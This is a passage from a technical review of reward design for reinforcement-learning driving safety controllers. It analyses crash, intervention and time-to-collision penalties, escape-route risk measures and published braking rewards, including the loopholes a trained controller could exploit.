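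A safety controller's reward therefore needs a test that can show whether it favors too little intervention or too much. The simplest test compares three fixed policies on the same drives: No-Op throughout, braking throughout, and braking only in danger. Over the 1,000 approaches in the earlier example, a controller that does nothing loses 120 points for the one crash and 5 for each of the ten near misses, for a total of −170. (The earlier total of −150 left out the breaches just before the crash.) Suppose each intervention lasts two seconds, or 20 steps, and prevents any crash or breach.

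| Reward | No-Op throughout | Braking throughout | Braking only in the 11 dangerous approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and breaches only | −170 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, minus 1 per step of intervention | −170 | −20,000 | −220 |
| The same, minus 0.1 per step of intervention | −170 | −2,000 | −22 |

A policy that brakes only in danger should score highest, but under the first reward it ties with one that brakes throughout. Under the second, it scores below No-Op because preventing a near miss loses 20 points and avoids a loss of 5. An intervention penalty of 1 worked in this report's first example only because each time step lasted a full second. The third reward ranks the policies sensibly.

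How No-Op should rank against constant braking depends on how common danger is, so the designer needs an indifference test. Under the third reward, braking loses 2 points per approach and No-Op loses 0.17. The two would tie if danger were about 12 times as common, with one crash in every 85 approaches. The designer then has to judge whether constant braking would be less bad than No-Op on such a road.

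The third column assumes perfect foresight, but the controller in the earlier example makes mistakes. It brakes in the 50 approaches that look riskiest and still loses 10 points in the others. With an intervention penalty of 0.1 per step, it scores −110, which beats No-Op. At 0.2 per step it scores −210, which is worse than No-Op, although a controller with perfect foresight would still beat No-Op with −44. A penalty that looks fine for an ideal controller can therefore make a realistic one score worse than No-Op under the written reward.

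Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of ranking into a score, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of drives, or of mixtures of drives, with the ranking by return. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree, X pairs tie only under the reward and Y pairs tie only in the person's ranking, then

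coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. If the designer ranks braking only in danger first, No-Op second and constant braking last, the three rewards in the table score 0, 1/3 and 1. In a test on a small artificial task, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. However, the coefficient counts every pair equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers the score no more than misordering two slightly different stops. It also detects rewards that favor reckless driving only if the list includes risky policies, such as the one that crashes on one drive in ten.

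### Would a realistic crash penalty stop the car?

Raising a crash penalty that is too low can stop a policy from driving. When Tang and colleagues raised theirs to 1,000, their policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre at all. Knox and colleagues anticipate this objection to higher penalties. In their view, a policy that stays parked has correctly learned that it drives too badly to be on the road, but has then got stuck there. They think the training method should solve this, either by starting from a better policy or by adding temporary guidance, such as a collision weight that rises gradually to its true value. The real harm of a crash is the same throughout training, so a penalty low enough to keep an unskilled policy driving will be too low once the policy improves.

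With success worth 10 and a crash worth minus one million, driving beats parking only if fewer than about one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. A policy early in training that crashes on one trip in ten averages about −100,000 points per trip, so it would do better to park. If a policy safer than one crash in 100,000 trips exists, it scores higher than parking, and the difficulty lies in finding it. But such a policy may not exist, because the simulator may contain cars that follow recorded paths and run into the controlled car whatever it does, or because the sensors may miss too much. In that case, parking is the best policy under that reward, and better training will not get the car moving.

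Even when a good enough policy exists, finding it from simulated crashes alone takes many trips. A policy that crashes once in 200,000 trips averages about 5 points per trip, but its returns have a standard deviation of roughly 2,200. Its average would be two standard errors above zero only after about 800,000 trips. A good starting policy shortens the search, but it doesn't reduce the number of trips needed to distinguish the average from zero.

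The experimental evidence favours Knox and colleagues but is not conclusive. The crash-free left turns in Tang and colleagues' tests suggest that a policy worth driving with may have existed even under the larger penalty. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a related failure in a robot arm that had to reach a goal among pillars. In early runs a collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without a guidance term ended up colliding every time, which the paper calls a failure to learn. But the reward also included a penalty for each time step, which the arm could stop incurring by colliding, so the objective may also have contributed. The experimenters avoided the problem by letting the arm pass through the pillars at a small penalty per step. They thus changed the objective to make learning easier, which Knox and colleagues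 advise against. Knox and colleagues did not show that a policy can learn to drive under a reward that passes their checks, and left that to future work.

For a safety controller, their reply is weaker. A reasonable starting policy is available, since the driving system can already drive and the controller can start at No-Op. But raising the crash penalty also changes which policy is best. If the penalty is 2 points for an intervention and one million for a crash, braking scores higher whenever the chance of a crash exceeds two in a million. Few sensors could establish that the chance is lower than that, so the controller would brake in almost every approach, which would be the correct behavior under that reward. A designer who sets a realistic penalty for crashes therefore has to set a realistic penalty for braking on the same scale.

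### What published rewards contain now

Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults three years after the survey. The simplest safety term in the work they reviewed is a fixed collision penalty, which treats a low-speed bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian alike. Most of the papers add their reward terms together without giving safety priority. Nine leave out comfort, and only two penalise hard braking, a penalty the reviewers note can conflict with safety. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. That criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, but less so for the preference and indifference tests, which take a few lines of arithmetic.

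*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and lists which ones use each reward term:

| Reward term | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Collision | 72 |
| Speed control | 59 |
| Steering cost | 21 |
| Braking cost or reward | 5 |
| Jerk | 4 |
| Time to collision | 2 |

Eleven papers also end the drive if the car stops moving for too long, which guards against parking but does not correct the reward that favors it. For a safety controller, the most important result is that few papers penalize needless braking, so a designer who copies a typical CARLA reward will probably copy one without that penalty. Whole driving policies partly make up for this with rewards for speed, but a controller that copies only the safety terms does not have those rewards.

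Some newer rewards do better on the preference test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and penalises low TTC, strong acceleration and jerk. Its collision penalty grows with speed and is scaled by a weight that varies randomly between simulated drivers. At 10 metres per second, with the weight in the middle of its range, a crash subtracts 2.5 points, so it ranks below parking. If only arrival and collision are counted, driving and parking score the same at one crash every three trips. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives 1 point for the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, so driving and parking score the same at one crash every 1.25 trips. Because the drive continues after a crash, a car that hits something and then arrives earns 0.25, more than a parked car.

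The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and adds 25 for arriving. Counting only these terms, a car that crashes about once per trip scores the same as one that stays parked, and further rewards for speed and progress make driving the better option. Methods of this type usually limit risk separately from the reward, so the trained car may be more careful than the reward alone would make it. Low penalties can also be deliberate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* draws each agent's collision weight at random from 0 to 1 to fill the simulator with varied drivers. Such a reward may suit simulated traffic, but it is a poor template for a safety controller.

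The way people choose these numbers has changed less. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. In a later survey that Knox reports in the lecture, 92% of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward that way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this overfits the reward to the conditions of the trial, so a reward tuned with one algorithm may work badly with another. They also observed experts judging how good each single action was, although training maximises the sum of rewards. That habit would explain how a crash penalty can look severe and still be small compared with the total progress reward for a whole drive.

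Trial and error is now partly automated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward based on the result. Before training, one of these systems, CARD, runs an automated form of the preference test by checking whether a candidate reward ranks earlier successful runs above failed ones. The result depends on how success is defined. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A check that used that benchmark to identify successful runs would have approved rewards that produced these policies.

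## Choosing the risk signal

Crashes are too rare for a controller to learn quickly from them alone. Over the 1,000 approaches, a reward that penalises only collisions is non-zero only once, at the moment of the one crash. Adding the penalty for a TTC under 2 seconds makes it non-zero about 70 more times, five in each of the ten near misses and about 20 before the crash. Q-learning passes a crash penalty back only one time step at a time, so a penalty that starts two seconds before contact saves about 20 of those steps.

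Training a controller to reduce a risk measure lowers the measured risk but may not lower the real risk. A designer has to check what each measure leaves out and how often it signals danger in ordinary driving, because the controller will brake to lower a false reading just as it would a true one.

### Hard thresholds and graded penalties

A hard threshold subtracts the same amount for every breach. A TTC of 1.9 seconds loses 1 point and so does a TTC of 0.2 seconds, so a controller that can't get back above the limit gains nothing by improving matters. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, use a graded penalty for a policy that follows other cars on a highway:

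risk term = (TTC / threshold)² − 1 if TTC is below the threshold; otherwise 0.

The settings come from *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, which uses a threshold of 4 seconds. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses an older graded form, the logarithm of TTC / 7, whenever the time to collision (TTC) is under 7 seconds. The table uses natural logarithms.

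| TTC | Hard limit at 2 s | (TTC / 4)² − 1 | log(TTC / 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 3 s | 0 | −0.44 | −0.85 |
| 2.01 s | 0 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 1.99 s | −1 | −0.75 | −1.26 |
| 1 s | −1 | −0.94 | −1.95 |
| 0.5 s | −1 | −0.98 | −2.64 |

The squared form changes fastest just below its threshold. A drop in TTC from 4 to 3 seconds lowers the reward by 0.44 points, while a drop from 1 second to 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. The squared form therefore rewards early action, but it is almost as flat as the hard limit in the last second before a crash. The logarithm changes fastest as TTC approaches zero. It also has no lower bound, so one reading close to zero can outweigh the rest of the drive.

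A graded penalty usually starts at a higher time-to-collision (TTC) threshold, so it also penalizes some ordinary driving. The 7-second limit in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* is the 10th percentile of TTC in recorded human car-following, so a tenth of those human readings would incur a penalty. Even a 2-second limit includes some human driving. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021) treats any TTC under 2 seconds as safety-critical, and the recorded human driver in its comparison reached a minimum of 1.73 seconds.

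This can bring back the over-braking in a safety controller. Suppose each of the 989 uneventful approaches includes one second at a TTC of 3 seconds. With ten time steps per second, the squared form subtracts about 4.4 points from each approach, or 4,300 in all, compared with 170 points for the crash and near misses under the hard limit. With the intervention penalty of 2 points per approach that gave a sensible ranking before, the controller now gains by braking in every approach where that would keep the TTC above 4 seconds. The designer would have to lower the threshold, reduce the weight on the risk term or raise the intervention penalty.

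The weight also has to suit the length of the time step. In the intersection study a step lasts 0.04 seconds and the risk term has a weight of 1.5, so a car at a TTC of 2 seconds loses 0.75 × 1.5 × 25, or about 28 points per second. Two seconds of that lose more than the 50 points for a crash, which also ends the episode. This is the same incentive to crash early that a long run of breaches created before. (The study also lists a weight of 50 for the collision term. If that multiplies the 50 points, a crash loses 2,500 and the problem disappears.)

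### Loopholes in time to collision

Grading the penalty does not help when time to collision (TTC) does not reflect the danger. The worst case is close following. If one car is 3 metres behind another and both are travelling at 20 metres per second, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the risk term is 0. A safety controller can exploit this by braking until the two speeds match, then handing back control with a gap of only 3 metres.

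If the car ahead then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the TTC drops from infinity to below 2 seconds in about 0.28 seconds. If the controlled car waits until that moment to brake equally hard, it will crash, because it needs 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 metres more than the other car to stop and started only 3 metres behind. Training will penalise following this closely only if cars in the simulator sometimes brake like this.

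Kumar and colleagues' reward includes a term for the gap itself, although their reason for adding it was that the TTC penalty encourages gaps that are too large. The desired gap is 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, which is 32 metres at 20 metres per second. With their settings the term simplifies to

gap reward = exp(−½ [ln(gap / desired gap)]²),

which is 1 at the desired gap, 0.79 at half or twice that distance and 0.06 at 3 metres. This removes most of the advantage of following closely. In a safety controller, however, a reward for holding the ideal gap would be a reason to take over ordinary driving. A penalty only for gaps that are too short would fit the job better.

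A controller can also avoid any penalty by keeping the TTC just above a hard limit. Suppose it starts braking at a gap of 20.1 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, then eases off so that the TTC stays at 2.01 seconds. The closing speed shrinks along with the gap, and after four seconds the car is 2.75 metres from the one ahead without having breached the limit. The squared penalty with a 4-second threshold subtracts about 0.75 at every step of this manoeuvre. The controller could still avoid that penalty by holding the TTC at 4.01 seconds, but this is much safer than holding it at 2.01.

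TTC also ignores vehicles outside the lane until they enter it. In a cut-in, the TTC term stays at 0 while the other car draws alongside and starts to turn, and by the time the formula applies there may be no room left to brake. Vehicles behind are ignored too. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) adds a second TTC term for the following vehicle, so that braking in front of a fast car lowers the reward, but the other loopholes remain.

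### Danger between the scored moments

A sound measure can still leave a loophole if the reward checks it too rarely. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo, scores planned paths against three reference paths per scene, each with a human rating from 0 to 10. A plan earns a reference path's full rating if it stays inside a box around that path, and exponentially less outside it. The benchmark compares the paths only at 3 and 5 seconds into the plan, so a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres between checks.

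Scoring a plan at only two points in time may be adequate for comparing finished planners. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, used the score as a training reward and found that a plan could swerve or jump between the two points without losing reward. They fixed this by scoring the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. The benchmark also uses only the plan's best match among the reference paths, which lets a planner specialise in whichever path is easiest to copy. They replaced the best match with an average whose weights depend only on the human ratings.

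On 100 held-out scenes, the original reward led to a score of 7.99, the extra points alone to 7.97 and the averaging alone to 8.15. Both changes together gave 8.13, or 8.21 after tuning. The extra points did not raise the score, but the held-out score is the standard one, which still covers only the points at 3 and 5 seconds, so it could not have registered an improvement between them. Finding out whether the repair worked would require measuring the motion between the scored points.

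A safety controller's reward would have the same gap if the designer calculated risk only on every fifth time step to save computing time, which is tempting with the more elaborate risk measures.

### Counting escape routes

The iPrism controller built by Cui and colleagues uses a measure that takes in traffic to the side and behind. An escape route is a path the car could follow over the next few seconds without hitting anything. The risk is the share of those routes that other road users remove:

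risk = (routes on an empty road − routes with traffic) / routes on an empty road.

In the 2022 version, Jha and colleagues give a small example. They divide the road ahead into cells and count the ones the controlled car can safely reach. One car is cutting in from the left while another drives straight in the right-hand lane. The controlled car could reach 12 cells on an empty road but can reach only three with both cars present, so the risk is (12 − 3) / 12 = 0.75. Removing only the car that is cutting in frees eight cells, so its share is 8/12, or 0.67. Removing only the other car frees one cell, a share of 0.08.

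The 2024 version measures the volume of the region the car could sweep through instead of counting cells. Each calculation took 0.61 seconds on average, which is far too slow for emergency braking. But the trained network doesn't need the reward, and it picks its action in 0.012 seconds. A designer can therefore use a risk measure in the reward that would be too slow to compute while driving.

At each time step the reward is

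α₀ × (1 − risk) + α₁ × path completion − α₂ × (1 if the controller intervenes, otherwise 0).

The reward has no collision term, so a controller that crashes loses only the reward from the rest of the drive. Nobody can apply the indifference test to this reward because the paper does not give values for the three weights.

Cui and colleagues tested several types of dangerous scenario in simulation, with about 1,000 variants of each. For each type, they trained the controller only on the variant with the highest average risk before the crash, then tested it on all the variants. They also ran an ablation, in which they removed the risk term and kept the rest of the reward, to see what that term contributed. The table shows how many of the driving system's crashes each controller prevented.

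| Controller | Car cuts in from behind (519 crashes) | Car ahead cuts in (170) | Car ahead slows to a stop (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the risk term | 252 (49%) | 167 (98%) | 103 (87%) |
| Learned, without the risk term | 3 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 102 (86%) |
| Fixed TTC rule | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 108 (92%) |

In a fourth type, a fast car runs into the controlled car from behind. The driving system crashed in 770 of 1,000 of these. Braking made matters worse, so a risk signal that covers the rear is of little use to a controller that can only brake. Cui and colleagues therefore let the controller accelerate, and it avoided 282 of the crashes (37%). They attribute many of the rest to cars approaching so fast that even full acceleration would not have helped.

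### What the iPrism results support

The cut-in results are strong evidence that this controller needed a risk term. The two learned controllers differed only in that term, and the one with it prevented 419 crashes, compared with six for the one without it. Cui and colleagues explain that without the term, the controller acts too early or too late. The controller with the term also prevented between 61% and 86% of crashes of the same three types when tested on a second driving system that was not used in training.

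The ablation does not show that counting escape routes is better than other risk terms, because no controller in the comparison learned from a graded time-to-collision (TTC) penalty or a plain collision penalty. The TTC entry in the table is a fixed braking rule, which fails on cut-ins because the other car is outside the lane until late. A controller trained with a TTC term in its reward might do better, since it could learn which camera images usually precede a low TTC.

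When the danger is straight ahead, the risk term has no measurable effect. The difference between 103 and 102 crashes is negligible, and the TTC rule's five-crash lead could easily be due to chance. In these scenarios, the learned controller first intervened 1.3 seconds earlier than the rule but prevented no more crashes, so some of that braking may have been earlier than necessary.

The controller prevented 67.8% of crashes by the paper's average, which gives each of the four types equal weight. It prevented 804 of the 1,577 crashes overall, or 51%.

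Cui and colleagues also compare how early each measure warns of a crash. Escape routes give 3.69 seconds of warning and TTC gives 0.83, but the comparison favours escape routes in two ways. The researchers calculated the routes from the paths the other cars later took, which would not be available to a car on the road. They also counted warning time as the unbroken run of non-zero risk up to the crash, so a measure that never returned to zero would get the best score. In Argoverse, a set of recorded real drives, the median escape-route risk for a whole scene was 0.09, so the measure is above zero for much of ordinary driving.

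Neither version reports how often the controller intervenes in ordinary driving. Both tested it only in scenarios designed to be dangerous. Cui and colleagues could have counted needless interventions in the 2,423 of the 4,000 scenarios above where the driving system avoided a crash unaided. They also left a fifth type of scenario, in which two other cars collide ahead, out of the controller's training and testing because the driving system never crashed in any of its 810 scenarios. That type was the best available check for false activations. The nearest thing to evidence is one illustrated run in the 2022 paper, in which the controller brakes just before a cut-in and stops intervening once the risk has fallen.

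### How a controller can game the escape-route score

The 2022 paper describes a case of specification gaming in its appendix. The reward term for low risk was so large that the controller kept the car stationary with the emergency brake, collecting reward at every step because the risk stayed low. Jha and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the term by a speed factor, so that a stationary car earns nothing. The factor is the distance covered in a step divided by the distance expected on an empty road.

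Their general formula includes the activation penalty mentioned earlier, but according to the same appendix, they set it to zero in the experiments because the sudden jump in reward interfered with learning. They also left out the comfort term. The reported drop in crashes therefore comes from a controller whose only penalty for needless braking was the lost speed.

The speed factor can make braking less rewarding in a given step, even when braking removes the risk. If driving at full speed carries a risk of 0.4, the term is worth 0.6. Slowing to half speed might remove the risk entirely, but the term is then worth only 0.5. Only the prospect of a later crash can make braking the better choice.

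In the 2024 formula the speed factor is missing and the activation penalty is back. Whether stopping pays then depends on the weights. A stationary car with no risk that is holding its brakes earns α₀ − α₂ per step, while a car driving at risk s earns α₀(1 − s) + α₁, if full progress counts as 1. Stopping wins when

α₀ × s > α₁ + α₂.

In the Argoverse drives, the risk was at least 0.52 in a tenth of time steps. If α₁ and α₂ added up to less than about half of α₀, a stationary car would get more reward than a moving one in all of those steps.

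A high score does not always mean danger, either. In one of the Argoverse scenes, an oversized vehicle takes up part of the controlled car's lane, but its driver does not intend to merge. The vehicle scores 0.69 because it blocks the routes on that side. A controller trained to lower the score would be rewarded for braking and dropping back, although a human driver might pass.

The score can also be low when the danger is real. Jha and colleagues look 3 seconds ahead. Suppose a car at 27.7 metres per second (100 km/h) is 80 metres from a stationary vehicle and can't change lanes. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 65 metres in those 3 seconds and hits nothing, so braking counts as an escape route. But the car is still moving at 15.7 metres per second with 15 metres left, and it needs 31 metres to stop. A longer horizon would catch this case, though predictions of other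 drivers' behaviour get less accurate the further ahead they extend.

Those predictions open another loophole, because during training iPrism predicts that every other car will keep its present speed and rate of turn. Following 3 metres behind another car at the same speed therefore counts as a safe route, so the score partly shares the worst weakness of TTC. Both papers also acknowledge that the score treats all escape routes as equally good. A controller could therefore raise its reward by giving up one comfortable route for two that barely clear the traffic.

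### A penalty based on worst-case clearance

Some risk measures assume that the car ahead may brake at any moment, which removes the reward for following closely. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a reward for a policy that controls the whole car through intersections without traffic lights.

Their reward ranks its objectives by weight, with progress and risk at 1, driving style at 0.25 and comfort at 0.0625. A crash, leaving the road or reaching the goal ends the drive, and the score for that event replaces all other reward terms in that step. Leaving the road loses 50 points, a crash loses between 25 and 50 depending on speed, and reaching the goal earns 50. These figures are lenient by the indifference test, because one arrival offsets one full-speed crash.

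The risk term averages two penalties. One uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthways and 0.5 metres sideways. The other uses a clearance that grows with speed, adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe distances. For a car ahead in the same direction,

clearance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v is the controlled car's speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The controlled car accelerates at a = 6 metres per second squared for a reaction time ρ of 0.3 seconds, then brakes gently at b = 4, while the car ahead brakes hard at B = 8. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the clearance is 6 + 0.3 + 59.4 − 25, or about 41 metres. Along the lane, the penalty is

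1 / [1 + (gap / clearance)⁴]⁴,

which is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. Following at 3 metres gets almost the whole penalty, where TTC gives none.

The speed-dependent penalty also applies in normal driving. It is still 0.27 at 32 metres, the gap that Kumar and colleagues treat as ideal for that speed. A safety controller trained on it would have a reason to brake even when the driving system was keeping a reasonable distance. The experiment couldn't reveal this because its cars never drove faster than 6 metres per second.

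For crossing traffic, Abouelazm and colleagues replace the clearance with a logarithmic TTC penalty that reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds, which avoids the unlimited penalty of the older form. Only the most threatening road user counts at any moment. They trained one policy on the full reward and another without the risk term, and tested both at intersections that neither had seen:

| Traffic density | Collisions: without risk term, with it | Left the road: without, with | Reached the goal: without, with |
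|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5%, 19.6% | 0.2%, 7.3% | 64.0%, 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9%, 30.5% | 0.1%, 8.9% | 45.5%, 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7%, 38.8% | 0.0%, 12.8% | 36.3%, 48.4% |

According to the paper's summary, collisions fell by 21% on average, which means 21 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms. The better policy still crashed in a fifth to two-fifths of its drives, so we can infer little from these results about how the reward would work in a policy good enough for the road. Like iPrism, the paper compares its risk term only with having none, so a simpler term might have done as well.

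The risk term did not make the car drive too cautiously. Average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 metres per second in light traffic and fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.78, in the heaviest traffic. No drive with the risk term ran out of time. However, this reward also gives credit for progress at every step, so the result may not hold for a safety controller whose reward does not.

The rise in cars leaving the road cancels almost half of the improvement in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive. The reward could also explain the rise. The car loses points at every step it is close to another vehicle, but loses almost none for being close to the edge of the road until it crosses it, so steering away from traffic and towards the edge scores well until then. Unlike a safety controller that can only brake, one that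 can change lanes could also steer this way, so its risk term would need to cover the road edge as well as other vehicles.

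## Charging for interventions and discomfort

A controller that loses nothing by braking will brake whenever the risk signal is above zero, however good that signal is. The reward therefore has to penalize braking, and the size of that penalty relative to the crash penalty determines how much danger justifies an intervention.

### How much danger justifies braking

Let C be the collision penalty and k the intervention cost, the amount subtracted from the return for an intervention. Let p₀ be the chance of a crash if the controller stays at No-Op, and p₁ the chance if it brakes, including the chance that a following car hits it from behind. No-Op is then worth −p₀C and braking is worth −p₁C − k, so braking scores higher when

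p₀ − p₁ > k / C.

The controller brakes only if braking cuts the probability of a crash by more than k / C. With k = 1 and C = 100, the cut has to exceed one percentage point. (If the reward also penalises threshold breaches, the breaches avoided count in favour of braking and the controller intervenes at a lower crash risk.)

No-Op loses 150 points over the 1,000 approaches, 140 of them in the 50 that look riskiest. That split is consistent with a crash risk of 1.8% in each of those 50 and about 0.0105% in each of the other 950, which adds up to one crash. The table excludes breaches and was calculated on the assumption that k is charged once per approach and that braking always prevents the crash.

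| Penalties | k / C | No braking | Braking in the riskiest 50 | Braking in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, C = 100 | 1% | −100 | −60 | −1,000 |
| k = 1, C = 10,000 | 0.01% | −10,000 | −1,050 | −1,000 |
| k = 100, C = 10,000 | 1% | −10,000 | −6,000 | −100,000 |

With k = 1 and C = 100, the best policy does not brake in the ordinary approaches. Raising C to 10,000 makes it brake in every approach again, because a risk of 0.0105% is now just enough to justify braking. Raising k to 100 as well multiplies every return in the top row by 100 and restores the original ranking. Only the ratio of k to C affects which policy is best, although very large values can still cause problems in training, as clipping does.

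The ratio doesn't have to be exact. With C = 100, any k between about 0.011 and 1.8 makes the controller brake only in the riskiest 50 approaches. That range is wide because the controller can distinguish the risky approaches from the rest. If fog made all 1,000 look alike, each would carry a risk of 0.1%, and the controller would brake every time for k below 0.1 and never for k above it.

To choose the ratio C / k, a designer has to decide how many needless interventions are as bad as one crash (100 in the top row). If the simulator contains no following traffic, k also has to account for the rear-end crashes that braking would cause on a real road. For example, if one hard stop in 200 causes a crash as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, k should be at least C / 200. A designer can also let training adjust k, using the constraint methods described later.

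### What to charge for

So far k has been a single penalty per intervention. A designer can apply the penalty to other things, but each choice leaves some bad braking lightly penalized.

| Charge on | Discourages | Leaves cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Each activation | Frequent interventions | One long, hard brake |
| Each second of intervention | Long interventions | Hard braking, which is over sooner |
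| Braking far from the hazard | Early braking | Late, hard braking |
| Squared deceleration | Hard braking | Early, gentle braking in every approach |
| Jerk | Abrupt changes | Holding the brakes on |
| Delay | Stopping and crawling | Short, needless jabs at the brakes |
| Risk to the car behind | Braking in front of close traffic | Braking too little for a real hazard |

The flat activation penalty has the most obvious fault, because the controller can keep braking without any further penalty. If a cyclist wobbles towards the lane twice in ten seconds, braking for one second each time incurs two penalties, while braking for the whole ten seconds incurs one. Once it has started braking, the controller has the same incentive to over-brake as one with no penalty. Penalising every time step of an intervention, as iPrism's activation penalty does, removes that fault but favours short, hard stops.

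A car can slow by 10 metres per second by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds, or hard, at 8 metres per second squared for 1.25 seconds. A charge of 1 point per second of braking subtracts 5 points for gentle braking and 1.25 for hard braking. A charge proportional to deceleration subtracts the same for both (2 × 5 = 8 × 1.25 = 10). A charge on squared deceleration subtracts more for hard braking, 80 points compared with 20.

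A combination gives the designer some control over braking strength. If each second of braking at deceleration a loses c + wa² points, shedding a speed Δv loses

(c / a + wa) × Δv,

which is smallest when a = √(c / w). With c = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the cheapest way to slow down is to brake at 3 metres per second squared.

Penalising deceleration alone does little to prevent over-braking, because the easiest way to brake gently is to brake early. In a simulation in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), peak deceleration was 4.4 metres per second squared when the car braked in anticipation of another car's lane change and 6.4 when it reacted late. Early braking is an improvement when the lane change happens, but in the 989 harmless approaches the same incentive produces unnecessary gentle braking unless the reward also penalises the intervention itself.

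### Braking rewards from 2017 to 2020

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, charged for braking according to distance. Their simulated car approached one pedestrian and chose every 0.1 seconds between no braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared. With their weights, the reward at each step was

−(0.001 × distance² + 0.1) × speed shed − (0.01 × speed² + 100, if the car hits the pedestrian).

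Slowing by 1 metre per second loses 2.6 points at a distance of 50 metres and 0.125 points at 5 metres, so the penalty strongly discourages early braking. At a given distance, hard and gentle braking lose the same number of points for the same reduction in speed. In the run that Chae and colleagues illustrate, the car began to brake about 20 metres from the pedestrian and stopped about 5 metres short. A steady stop from 50 km/h over that stretch loses about 3 points, and the same stop made 30 metres earlier would lose about 24. Hitting the pedestrian at 50 km/h loses about 102 points, so k / C for the late stop is about 3%.

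The crash penalty grows with speed to give the car an incentive to slow down even when it can't avoid a collision, but the weights make this incentive very weak. A crash at 60 km/h loses 102.8 points and one at 10 km/h loses 100.1. Slowing by 1 metre per second from 60 km/h reduces the crash penalty by only 0.32 points, which is less than the braking penalty at any distance beyond about 15 metres. In the tests, the controller braked fully before the unavoidable crashes despite this weak incentive.

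The pedestrian crossed in half of the training drives and stayed on the pavement in the other half. Chae and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials at each of 16 values of time to collision, measured when the pedestrian started to cross. The car hit the pedestrian in 61% of trials at 0.9 seconds, 19% at 1.1 and 0.7% at 1.3, and in none at the values from 1.5 to 3.9 seconds. When the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, the car always passed without an unnecessary stop.

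This is encouraging evidence that a penalty for braking can prevent needless stops without causing crashes, but Chae and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty for comparison. They also counted only needless stops, so they would have missed a car that slowed sharply for no reason and drove on. Their controller also received the pedestrian's position almost exactly.

The way Chae and colleagues trained their controller may make it brake at a crash risk below k / C. Crashes were so rare that learning was unstable, so they stored crashes in a separate "trauma memory" and added ten crash steps to every batch of 32 ordinary ones. Training then settled after about 2,000 episodes. But when the same situation only sometimes ends in a crash, replaying the crashes more often raises the network's estimate of the danger.

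Vasquez and Farooq (2019), in *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System Using Naturalistic Dataset*, added comfort. They trained on the recorded movements of people crossing a virtual road, with three penalties:

−0.1 × speed, if there is an accident; −0.01 × speed at every step; −0.01 × brake level × |jerk| at every step.

An ordinary jerk penalty discourages the controller from releasing the brakes when the danger has passed, because releasing them changes the acceleration as abruptly as applying them. If a stop ends the drive, as it did here, a controller could avoid the penalty for releasing the brakes by holding them until the car stops. Vasquez and Farooq's formula fixes this common fault by multiplying jerk by the brake level, which is zero after a full release, so the release incurs no penalty.

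The speed penalty is more troubling. It was meant to stop the car from risking a pass before the pedestrian stepped out. But the car loses as many points in ten steps at its initial 40 km/h as it does for hitting the pedestrian at that speed, and stopping ends the penalties. The reward therefore favours an early stop, and over a long approach it can favour a crash over continuing to drive.

In the one test drive plotted, the jerk term halved the mean jerk. No policy had an accident, with or without the term, because the car always had ample time to stop. The experiment shows that the term can smooth an easy stop, but it didn't test whether the term makes hard stops less safe.

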